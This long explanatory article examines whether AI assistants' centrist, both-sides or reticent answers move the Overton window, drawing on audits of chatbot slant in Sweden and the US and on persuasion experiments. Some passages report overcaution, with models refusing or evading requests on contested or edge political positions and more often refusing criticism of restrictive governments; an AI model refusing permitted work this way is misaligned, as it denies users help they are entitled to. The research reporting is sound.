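# Do AI assistants' centrist answers change the Overton window?

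## The Overton window and what a centrist answer could do to it

The Overton window is the range of positions on an issue that the mainstream public regards as acceptable to hold or propose at a given time. It is named after Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which often answer questions about such issues from the middle, by offering a compromise, summarizing both sides, or giving no view at all. Whether these answers change the window depends on how the window is defined, and people have used the term for several different things.

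### Overton's idea and its later additions

According to the Mackinac Center, Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain to prospective donors why they should fund a think tank, which cannot pass laws, instead of politicians, who can. He argued that politicians can enact only what falls within a narrow range of ideas, which he called the "window of political possibilities", and that a think tank can try to change that range.

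According to Joseph Lehman (2009), a colleague of Overton's who later became the center's president, Overton observed that one can arrange the policies on any issue in order from less freedom to more. He drew the scale vertically so that nobody would mistake it for left and right. At any moment, only a range of neighbouring policies on the scale is acceptable. Lehman uses tax rates, the simplest case, as an example in *The Overton Window*, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire. The scale runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and a lawmaker who wants to be re-elected will neither triple the income tax nor abolish it, even if one of those rates would be better policy.

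Overton's favourite example was schooling in Michigan, which Russell (2006) retold in the center's first essay on the window for a general audience. In the 1980s a Michigan politician could propose small changes to home-schooling rules but could not safely support charter schools (publicly funded schools with independent management). Over the following years the upper edge of the window rose until politicians could advocate charter schools without losing elections. The lower edge rose too, and new restrictions on home schooling became politically risky.

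The window can be seen as an interval with two edges. It shifts when both edges move in the same direction, widens when they move apart, and shrinks when they move toward each other. Attitudes toward drunk driving in the United States are a clear example of a shift. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), society was lenient about it a few decades ago, but a politician who proposed weaker laws today would be wildly unpopular.

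Others added several familiar parts of the concept, including its name, which Lehman and his colleagues supplied when Overton died in 2003. The New Republic claimed in 2016 that Overton never put the idea on paper, though other accounts credit him with a brochure. Either way, what he thought is known mostly from his colleagues' recollections. The best-known addition is a scale with six steps: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. The conservative writer Joshua Treviño published it in 2006, in a post that the progressive site Daily Kos reproduced at length. Treviño presented the six steps as an idea's path to legitimacy, then introduced Overton's window separately as a tool for judging progress.

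Overton ordered policies by how much government they involve, while Treviño ordered ideas by their standing with the public. A policy can have any standing, however much government it involves. Later writers merged the two scales, and not always in the same way. The New Republic placed "acceptable" ideas just outside the window, but Treviño called school vouchers merely acceptable and placed them inside it.

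The term's meaning has also spread from legislation to speech. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* defined it as the acceptable range of public discourse, which covers what anyone can say, not just what a candidate can campaign on. This broader sense is the useful one for AI assistants, since few of their users are legislators.

Writers disagree about what moves the window. The Mackinac Center says that politicians mostly follow, and that the window moves as social norms slowly change. Families, schools, churches and the media help to set those norms. The Daily Kos author drew a more tactical lesson from Treviño, that activists who argue for extreme positions make formerly radical ones look moderate by comparison. The New Republic objected that such accounts overstate the influence of a handful of activists and give too little attention to the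 voters whose opinions change. On either of the first two accounts, an assistant could affect the window, by helping to set norms much as the media do or by choosing which extremes to mention for comparison.

### Opinions, and beliefs about other people's opinions

Studies of political influence often conflate issue polarisation, which is how far apart people's own opinions are, with the perceived norm, which is what a person believes others think or find acceptable. The window depends largely on the perceived norm. The Mackinac Center implies this when it describes politicians as bound by what is popular, "or at least their sense of it". Lehman concedes in The Daily Wire that the location of the edges is a judgment call. Similarly, a tenant deciding whether to speak up at a neighbourhood meeting has to guess what her neighbours think.

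Private opinion and the Overton window can diverge widely. Suppose that 60 of 100 residents privately want the city to cap rents, but each of them believes that only 20 do. Psychologists call this mismatch pluralistic ignorance. A survey would find a majority for the cap, but residents would keep quiet about it, and candidates who shared their mistaken belief would avoid the subject. If an assistant told everyone the true figure, the cap could enter the window without anyone changing their mind about rents. Opinion could also change without moving the window, if an assistant persuaded many people one by one but each still believed they were alone.

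Acceptance also differs from majority support. Treviño noted that vouchers had become a normal part of political debate in Michigan despite heavy defeats there. Lehman likewise writes that the window shifts only if people prefer a policy "or at least accept" it.

The Overton window also depends on whose acceptance counts. The New Republic argued that the Republican and Democratic bases each had their own window and that the country no longer had one. That may overstate the division, but national averages can mislead. If 80 per cent of one party's voters and 20 per cent of the other's find a proposal acceptable, and the parties are equally large, the national figure is 50 per cent, which describes neither group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how AI systems represent disagreement, use the same percentages to warn that a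 model can match the national average perfectly while reversing the two groups' views.

Most studies of chatbots and politics measure opinions. Participants rate how far they agree with a policy, talk with a chatbot or read its answer, and rate their agreement again. This is a reasonable way to study issue polarisation, but the window could move without those ratings changing. Other work measures people's reaction to the answer itself. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans whether they approved of AI responses on 20 contested issues, but a person may well approve of an answer that lists a view she still considers unacceptable. To study the window, researchers would have to ask something closer to "Would most people in your town think it acceptable for a candidate to propose this policy?"

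### Three ways to answer from the middle

Centrist framing takes three forms, which differ enough that a finding about one may not apply to the others. The question of whether a city should cap rents can illustrate the differences.

An assistant that takes a middle position endorses a compromise. Asked about rent control, it might answer: "A moderate limit would work best, such as inflation plus two points a year, with new buildings exempt so that developers keep building." This is a policy recommendation, even if it sounds neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that no neutral point exists on the political spectrum, because the moderate views between left and right are a political position too. The midpoint also depends on which proposals are being debated. Between a total freeze and a cap of 4 per cent a year, it is 2 per cent.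 If the debate runs from a cap of 4 per cent to one of 10, the midpoint is 7, even though the housing market is the same.

A both-sides answer sets out the main opposing views and leaves the choice to the user: "Supporters of a cap argue that it protects tenants from sudden increases and keeps communities together. Opponents argue that it discourages building and leaves newcomers with fewer flats. Much depends on which of these you care about more." Stray and colleagues tested almost exactly this form. They had OpenAI's GPT 5.4 write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. On average, approval from the two sides differed by less than 5 per cent, and approval was less than 10 per cent lower than for an answer that took the reader's side. The researchers had to request this form because the models they tested did not produce it by default.

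Reticence means that the assistant gives no view. It might say, "I don't take positions on political questions like this one. The city council's website lists the current rules and the dates of public hearings." Fisher and colleagues divide reticence into refusal, where the model gives no answer, and avoidance, where it offers related information instead. Avoidance can carry a slant. In their example, a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies that the current share is 30 per cent. The reply is factual, but a user may take it as an endorsement of 30 per cent.

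Models with similarly central default answers can also differ widely in what else they will produce. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, first without a role and then in the role of people with extreme views. The researchers measured how much of the compass each model's essays covered. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both sat near the centre by default, but GPT-4's essays covered about 45 per cent of the compass and DeepSeek-V2's less than 6 per cent. These are older models, and another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated the essays, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The study's "windows" are the ranges of views the models will express, not the range the public accepts. Still, a user who pressed for more than the first answer would find a much wider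 range of views in GPT-4 than in DeepSeek-V2.

### Three predicted effects

People who worry about centrist answers have at least three outcomes in mind, and each corresponds to a different movement of the window's edges.

Entrenchment means that the window's edges stop moving or move more slowly. A middle position can cause this because the compromise comes from the existing debate, so an assistant that recommends it keeps steering users back to where the debate already stands. Reticence can also cause entrenchment. Fisher and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophical work, argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. According to an article from Stanford's business school, chatbots that veer toward neutrality could likewise inadvertently reinforce the status quo.

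Entrenchment is easy to confuse with a pull toward the midpoint, but a study in a city that already has a very strict cap would separate them. Entrenchment would lead people who consult an assistant to defend the cap, while a pull toward the midpoint would lead them to want it loosened. Where the existing law is already a compromise, both effects would lead people to support it, so a study there could not tell them apart.

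The window narrows when its edges move inward. Suppose a user asks about housing a dozen times and always hears about moderate rent caps, but never about abolishing all rent rules or about city ownership of rented housing. She may conclude that serious people do not discuss those two policies, even if the assistant never argues against them. The middle position should have this effect most directly. A both-sides answer can have it too if both sides are mild, and so can reticence if users take a refusal as a sign that the topic is improper. Convergence of opinions would be weak evidence for narrowing, since people can agree more and remain just as tolerant of those who disagree.

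Legitimation means that one edge of the window moves outward to include a fringe view. The both-sides answer seems the most likely to cause this, because it gives each view similar space and a similar tone, and a reader may infer that the views have similar support. Suppose the rent answer had a third paragraph beginning: "Others argue that the city should seize all rented buildings without compensation." A reader who rejects the idea may still come away thinking that a fair number of people hold it and that it is respectable to argue for it. When the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one view, the result is false balance, which Fisher and colleagues warn can mislead users about the legitimacy of the weaker view. On questions of value, where no expert verdict exists, the worry is only that the answer could raise the view's standing.

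Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each view has. An experiment based on their proposal could give one group the rent answer with the seizure paragraph, another the answer without it, and a third the answer with both the paragraph and a poll figure showing how few people agree. If the figure removes the paragraph's effect, readers had taken the paragraph as a sign of how many people hold the view; if the effect remains, including the view was enough to cause it.

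The table sets out what a study would have to find.

| Effect | Form most likely to produce it | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Middle position, reticence | After a major event, regular users' opinions and perceived norms change more slowly than those of similar non-users | Both groups change at the same pace |
| Narrowing | Middle position, or a both-sides answer with two mild sides | Users rate outlying positions as less acceptable to propose and expect more disapproval for voicing them | Users' opinions converge, but they rate outlying positions as before |
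| Legitimation | Both-sides answer that lists a fringe view | Users think that more people hold the view, or that a candidate could propose it | Users learn that the view exists, but find it no more acceptable |

These effects can occur together. Imagine five residents who rate their views on a scale from 0 (no rules on rents) to 10 (the city seizes all rented buildings). They start at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. After some months of both-sides answers, they are at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average is still 5, but the standard deviation has fallen from about 2.3 to 1.4, so their opinions have converged. Now suppose that one of the five thought at the start that a candidate could respectably propose seizure, and that three think so at the end because the answers kept listing it as a side. The window has widened at the top, although nobody has moved close to 10. A study that measured only opinions would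 detect the moderation but not the wider window.

A single answer can also narrow the window at one end and widen it at the other. If the assistant lists seizure but leaves out the abolition of all rent rules, both edges may rise, shifting the whole window. An answer that looks balanced could cause this shift.

### The case that a full answer widens the range

There is a serious argument that a good both-sides answer widens the Overton window. Sorensen and colleagues call a model "Overton-pluralistic" when its answer to a question contains the whole window, which they define as the set of all reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A user who has heard only of a rent cap or no cap would then also hear about rent subsidies, public building programmes and stronger protection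 against eviction, if those count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, whereas models often give confident single opinions that can sway users. Stray and colleagues appeal to John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views in their most persuasive form. Their approval figures suggest that readers on both sides will tolerate such an answer.

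A comprehensive answer also differs from a cautious, neutral-sounding one. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* describes Poole-Dayan and colleagues' OvertonScore, which measures the share of views within the window that a model's response includes. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, reports a moderate negative correlation between this score and political neutrality. Evidence that cautious, neutral-sounding answers narrow the window would therefore not show that comprehensive ones do.

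The argument is stronger for the individual user than for the public's window. An answer that reproduces *W(x)* shows the user everything that already counts as reasonable, but somebody has to decide what counts. One method Sorensen and colleagues propose is a poll with a minimum threshold of support. Charter schools might well have failed such a test in 1980s Michigan. An assistant built this way could widen the range of views each user considers and still help keep the public's window where it was. Unpopular views could also qualify under the criterion of suggestive evidence, but that requires a judgment about evidence that many political questions do not allow.

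Including more views again raises the question of which views have standing. Wu and Bodhwani insist that coverage counts only when the views have human support, so a long list of positions made up by a model does not qualify. Of the 29 works that met their criteria, only four dealt with coverage of viewpoints, and all four used an aggregate population as the reference, without breaking it down by country or social group. Widening the window and legitimizing a view may be the same process, in which an assistant names a view that the user had not taken seriously and she then takes it more seriously. Whether this educates her or distorts her understanding depends on how much support and evidence the view has.

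Length is also a practical obstacle. Fisher and colleagues warn that answers with many perspectives can overload the reader, and Stray and colleagues add that including one group's perspective may lower another group's approval of the response. Developers therefore have reasons to cut a comprehensive answer to two short paragraphs. This would probably remove subsidies and building programmes from the rent answer first, leaving the user with only a rent cap or no cap.

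## Audits of assistants' answers: where the middle lies and what is left out

People who worry about centrist answers assume that assistants give them. Researchers test this with audits, asking several models the same political questions and classifying the replies. In two audits from 2026, each covering six models, OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote the most balanced texts on Swedish politics but gave the most one-sided answers on American politics.

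### Two audits that seem to disagree

Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write about 107 policy propositions, such as "Sweden should adopt the euro" (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They took 97 of these from online voting guides, which match users with parties, and added ten of their own. They paired each proposition with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, letters, policy briefs and social media captions. Each task had a neutral version, one that asked for support and one that asked for opposition. Between 30 July and 12 August they sent 148,302 requests, all in Swedish. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then graded the texts on a five-step scale from wholly in favour to wholly against, with a separate category for refusals.

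In Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma said the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the exception and differed from the others on migration, crime and gender.

Only OpenAI's model wrote mainly balanced texts. On 77 of the 107 issues, at least half of its replies to neutral prompts were neutral or ambivalent. Gemini reached that level on 43 issues, Claude on 31, Mistral on 22, DeepSeek on 11 and Grok on 9. On 50 issues, most of Grok's replies gave only the case in favour, and most of DeepSeek's did so on 38.

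For the American audit, The Washington Post took more than two dozen questions from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford and asked six models to answer each in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, and it endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and the abolition of the electoral college. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the ChatGPT model as GPT-5.5. Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers. The table combines Business Today's breakdown of the American shares with the Swedish counts.

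| Developer | US: left only | US: both sides | US: right only | Sweden: issues with mostly balanced texts (of 107) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 17% | 3% | 77 |
| Anthropic | 43% | 57% | 0% | 31 |
| xAI | 40% | 27% | 33% | 9 |
| Google | 7% | 93% | 0% | 43 |

Part of the conflict may come from comparing different models under the same brand name. The Swedish team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the Post used the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. For OpenAI, the Swedish team used a May 2026 version of "GPT Chat Latest", a name the company can keep while replacing the model. Only Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same version name in both audits, and both models were largely one-sided in each. DeepSeek rarely wrote balanced texts in Swedish and gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 per cent of its American answers.

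The length allowed also affects whether an answer covers both sides. A 30-word limit leaves about 15 words for each side, whereas the Swedish requests allowed several hundred words. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that Claude normally has more room for context when it discusses politics. The limit cannot fully explain one-sided answers, since Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nine times out of ten. But it does put a model at a disadvantage if it would have presented the opposing view in a second paragraph.

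The Post also sent its questions through an API, a programming interface that leaves out the instructions companies add to their consumer products. Such instructions can change answers considerably. Stanford GSB reports that in the Dartmouth and Stanford research, telling a model to be neutral was enough to produce answers that readers found less biased and of higher quality. OpenAI and Google both told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

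The Post also used few questions. The published shares are all consistent with a set of 30, in which case one answer changes a share by more than three percentage points. The Post asked each question five times and found the shares fairly stable, so chance variation between replies is a minor problem, but a different set of 30 questions could have given different figures.

### An average can hide one-sided answers

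The two teams also measured different things. The Post sorted arguments into left and right, while Bruinsma and colleagues recorded whether a text supported the proposition, whatever its political direction. Their neutral prompts leaned toward support, as in "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 issues.

As a result, the models argued for politically opposed proposals. On a scale from −2 (wholly against) to +2 (wholly in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, as conservative parties want to do. They were also mildly in favour of banning burqas in public and of prison sentences for children. Few people would hold all of these views. The models end up in the middle of Swedish politics partly because they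 argue for whatever proposal they are given, whether it comes from the left or the right. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that a score near zero can come from balanced texts or from one-sided texts that cancel out.

In the American figures, the share of right-only answers minus the share of left-only answers is −7 for both Gemini and Grok. An audit that published only this average would place both models slightly left of centre. But Gemini's framing is centrist, since it nearly always presents both sides, while Grok presents only one side in 73 per cent of answers, and which side depends on the topic. On trans rights, for example, The Decoder reports that Grok gave only the right-leaning position.

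Both methods of grading are open to doubt. The Swedish team has prepared 540 texts for two people to grade independently to check Gemini 2.5 Flash's grades, but this work is not finished. At the Post, a second model's coding matched the reporter's in 98 per cent of cases, which shows that the coding was consistent but not that "left" and "right" were the right categories. The Decoder objects that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer may simply be accurate.

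### Whose centre?

Calling an answer centrist requires a reference point, and at least three are in use: the midpoint between the parties, the average voter, and the text the model learned from.

Bruinsma and colleagues compared six models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The voting guides record each party's position on an issue as −2, −1, +1 or +2, and the researchers averaged the distance between each model's score and each party's position. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party and Sweden's largest, had the smallest average distance from every model, ranging from 1.45 to 1.52, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

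These distances are also hard to interpret for a balanced model, because the guides offer no neutral option and so no party can score 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, which is 1 or 2 points from every party. It would be closest to the party that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree". For OpenAI's model in particular, closeness to a party may therefore reflect how emphatically that party answers more than any shared opinion.

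The issue of a third legal gender shows how much the reference point matters. Three parties fully support it, four fully oppose it and the Liberals mildly oppose it, so the average of the eight is about −0.4. Grok scored −0.46 and the other models +0.83, so Grok differed from the other models but was the closest to the party average. Weighting the parties by size would move that average further toward opposition, because the three largest parties in parliament at the time, the Social Democrats, the Sweden Democrats and the Moderates, were all fully opposed. On other issues the pattern reverses. When asked whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, the other five models averaged almost exactly 0, while Grok scored +1.2, on the side of the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats.

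If voters are the standard instead, the same answer can be left-leaning in one country and centrist in another. In the Post's test, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup. In Sweden, which abolished it long ago, that answer would be uncontroversial. Single-payer health care is a left-wing proposal in the United States, while Sweden already pays for most care out of taxes.

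The Swedish results may look more moderate than earlier American ones because the political centre differs between the two countries. In IssueBench, the English-language test that the Swedish team adapted, Röttger (2026) and his co-authors found that all ten models agreed more with Democratic than with Republican voters on a subset of issues. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that Sweden is generally further to the left on taxes and welfare, so a model that resembles American Democrats would be nearer to the Swedish centre. But the two studies differ in models and issues, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

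Evidence from outside the United States is thin. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a study from early 2026 in which Danish researchers asked models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests. This method asks for the model's own position, which a user who wants help with a letter doesn't ask for. Miyazaki and Hall, who ran an experiment during Japan's 2026 Lower House election, describe the literature as "overwhelmingly US-centric", even though people use American models worldwide.

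The training text provides a third centre, which nobody can observe directly. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that the data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic people. The Swedish scores are consistent with a shared source. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral come from companies in the United States, China and France, yet across the 107 issues, each of the six models' scores correlated at about 0.8 on average with those of the other five. Similar training methods or the wording of the propositions could also produce this pattern.

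The three reference points would have different effects on the Overton window. If an assistant followed the midpoint between parties, its answers would move with the parties, and if it followed polls, they would move with the public. An assistant that reproduced the balance of its training text would keep reflecting past writing until its developer retrained it, which would tend to entrench the existing window in a period of fast change. None of the audits can show which reference point an assistant follows, because each records answers at a single moment.

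### What the models leave out

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's "windows", introduced above, measure what a model will write beyond its default answer. The researchers had each model write essays in eight extreme roles spaced around the edge of the Political Compass, such as an authoritarian of the economic left. The graded essays for each role gave a point on the map. The points would lie far apart if the model played every role faithfully, but a role it refused or softened would leave a point near the middle. The researchers outlined the model's window from these points and measured its area as a share of the whole map.

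The shares ran from 0.3 per cent for Claude 2.1 to 67.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most models would not or could not write from authoritarian positions, left or right, or from economically right-wing, socially liberal ones. They had much less trouble with extreme left-wing liberal views, and most of their default answers were also left-wing and liberal. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi cannot always tell whether a model was unwilling or unable. A small model, for example, may write a tame authoritarian essay because it is bad at playing roles.

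The newest of these models, GPT-5 mini, dates from August 2025, and several go back to 2023. The windows mostly widened over that period. Llama 2 covered 1.7 per cent of the map, Llama 3 14.8 per cent and Llama 4 50.6 per cent. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives the number of models as 28, but the table lists 27. The text says seven models cover more than half the map, but the table shows eight. The table also gives Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identical default positions, although their windows cover 0.3 and 51.4 per cent of the map, which may be a copying error. The large differences between models are probably real despite these discrepancies, since two people checked 248 of the essay ratings and agreed with the automatic rater about 90 per cent of the time on whether an essay was for or against.

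The Swedish audit suggests that current models will argue either side of an ordinary political issue if someone asks. Requests for a supportive text succeeded 83 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and requests for an opposing text at least 97 per cent of the time. The models refused fewer than 1 per cent of all requests. Nearly all the propositions tested came from voting guides, so they were already part of Swedish political debate. The audit could therefore hardly detect whether the models leave out ideas that no party discusses.

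Refusals are far more common on deliberately provocative requests. SpeechMap, an open research project, tracks how models respond to requests for help with controversial speech. Overall, it classifies about 64 per cent of responses as complete, 28 per cent as denials and 7 per cent as evasive. These totals barely changed when the project replaced the model that classifies the responses, so they do not seem to depend on the choice of classifier. However, they combine results from many models, some of them old. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, ran more than 500 prompts on contested issues and found that refusals had declined since 2024. It ranked xAI's Grok 4 as the most open model and Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as the most restrictive.

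Assistants therefore seem to be reticent less often on the issues parties campaign on, where reticence is rare, than on positions toward the edges of political debate. Reticence about those positions could narrow the Overton window, because users would find that an assistant helps with familiar positions but is reluctant to help with unfamiliar ones. SpeechMap's developer similarly argues that models that refuse certain topics "shape the boundaries of expression".

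The boundary can also depend on the country a user asks about. For *An Export We Don't Want*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested requests for material critical of political authorities. Models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict such speech and 14 per cent of those about countries that permit it. Someone who wants to criticize a repressive government may therefore get less help than someone who wants to criticize a tolerant one, even if both live in the same place. In such cases the assistant is more cautious where the government permits less, and a government may permit much less than its public would accept.

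### False claims and balanced answers

Answers that present both sides risk misleading readers when one side is false. Claims that large-scale fraud decided an American election are a useful test, because many people believe them and the evidence is heavily against them. Presenting them as one of two reasonable views would be false balance.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, examined the subject in an expert brief in August 2026. Hendrix (2026) discussed the brief with Lawrence Norden, one of its authors, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. According to a news digest, AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*, the center found that the major chatbots reject false claims about elections, but that image generators from the same companies produced fake evidence on request.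 If the digest is right, the chatbots do not extend their habit of balance to this kind of falsehood. The digest is a second-hand account and gives no rates for particular models or claims.

Rejecting a well-known conspiracy theory is also easier than getting ordinary facts right. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study's 90 per cent failure rate on election questions also counts answers that fell short on bias or choice of sources, so it is not a rate of factual errors.

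Facts alone cannot settle questions of value, and a model can give balanced treatment to surprisingly extreme positions. The Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini, the most consistently balanced model, was the only one to offer an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the American economy. This is the clearest example in these audits of an answer that could make a fringe view seem legitimate. The other models left the argument out, which avoids legitimising conquest but also settles for the user that the question has only one respectable answer. Audits record only what a model wrote, so experiments are needed to show whether readers come away thinking that conquest is more acceptable.

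### What developers aim for

Companies describe their political aims in similar but not identical terms. OpenAI's spokesperson told Schaul that the company built ChatGPT to be "objective by default" and to help people explore different perspectives. Google's spokesperson said the company designed Gemini to give balanced responses that favour no ideology. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch.

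A model could meet one of these aims and miss another. Equal treatment might mean writing a good essay for whichever side the user requests, which is close to what the Swedish audit tested with its supporting and opposing prompts. Google's aim suggests giving both sides even when the user has not asked for them. Objectivity might require a one-sided answer where the evidence is one-sided. People who disagree about whether ChatGPT or Claude is "biased" are sometimes disagreeing about which of these standards to apply.

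xAI has presented Grok differently. Musk promotes it as "truth-seeking" and opposed to "woke" AI, and Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, says he has stated that he wants it closer to his own political views. SpaceX, which now owns the chatbot, did not respond to Schaul's request for comment. In the American test Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, yet its left-only answers still outnumbered its right-only ones. Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Marketing is evidently a poor guide to a model's answers.

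An executive order signed by President Trump requires the AI models that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Agencies still need a reference point to decide what counts as neutral on, say, the death penalty. Democrats fear that the order will push models to the right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* accepts that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, but argues that pressure to make them more conservative would also undermine trust.

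In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would try to make the default version as neutral as possible, but that the real solution was personalization, because "neutral" means different things to different people. If assistants were personalized enough, there would be no single default answer to audit.

### The same question from different users

Nearly all audits send questions from a blank account, but ordinary users have a history with their assistant, and ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything. Fisher and colleagues distinguish two ideals for this situation. Under uniform neutrality, the model should give about the same answer to a question whatever information it has about the user. Under reflective neutrality, each user gets a model that matches their own leaning.

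Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested which of these ChatGPT resembles in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first reported their party and voting intentions, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's own account. One question was which Senate candidate in Texas would suit a voter whose main concern is the cost of living.

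The extension asked every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers used the two answers without memory to measure how much the slant varies by chance, and could then check whether turning memory on added to that variation. Two AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which setting had produced it.

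Memory made a small difference. The gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) larger than the gap between two answers without it. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. The judges found no substantial change in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize. CITP calls these results preliminary, and the average could hide larger shifts among people who often discuss politics with ChatGPT.

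The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the campaign group Ekō found Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok recommending candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections. The two findings could both be true, because the entry gives no rate and even 2 recommendations in 576 answers would make it correct to write that ChatGPT recommends candidates.

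On this evidence, ChatGPT is much closer to uniform than to reflective neutrality. A Democrat and a Republican in Ohio who ask about the same Senate race will get answers that differ slightly in emphasis, probably in a direction each of them likes. This little personalization would hardly stop a shared default from influencing what both regard as a normal political position. Altman's proposal would have to be much stronger to give them separate Overton windows.

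## Experiments on opinions: do conversations with chatbots move people to the middle?

Researchers test whether assistants' answers change people's minds by randomly assigning participants to different chatbots or texts and comparing their opinions. In most of these experiments, researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to moderate, contradict or persuade people, and it usually succeeded to some degree. Experiments with ordinary answers have found smaller effects, and in one with 1,912 participants, average opinion moved slightly away from the middle.

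### Bots that argue for the midpoint

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, built a chatbot to move people to the centre. In December 2024 he asked 811 Americans how much the next administration should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level. He excluded people who chose 4 at the start and gave the rest six minutes to chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For about half of them, he instructed the model to argue for option 4 and to state clearly that this moderate position was best. He gave it two sets of fact-checked arguments, one for people who wanted less support and one for people who wanted more. The model therefore argued for the middle position much more insistently than an ordinary default answer would.

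| Change after the conversation | Moderating bot (393 people) | Comparison bot (418 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the midpoint | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| Same distance | 62.6% | 84.2% |
| Further from the midpoint | 4.6% | 6.7% |

On average, the moderating bot brought people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the comparison bot did. The standardized effect (*d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread of the answers) was about 0.42. Researchers commonly call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points. About a month later, Walter contacted the participants again from a different account with a seemingly unrelated survey, so that they would not guess what he hoped to hear. Seventy per cent took part, and the effect was still statistically significant.

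Walter calls the comparison bot neutral, but he instructed it to make participants "feel validated in their opinions" and to keep them from changing their minds. The 0.39 points therefore measure the difference between a bot that moves people towards the centre and one that discourages them from changing their opinions. A passive comparison might well have given a smaller figure, because some people change their answer whenever a survey repeats a question, and a bot that keeps endorsing their first answer makes that less likely.

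Because the midpoint was also the existing policy, the experiment cannot separate a pull toward the middle from entrenchment.

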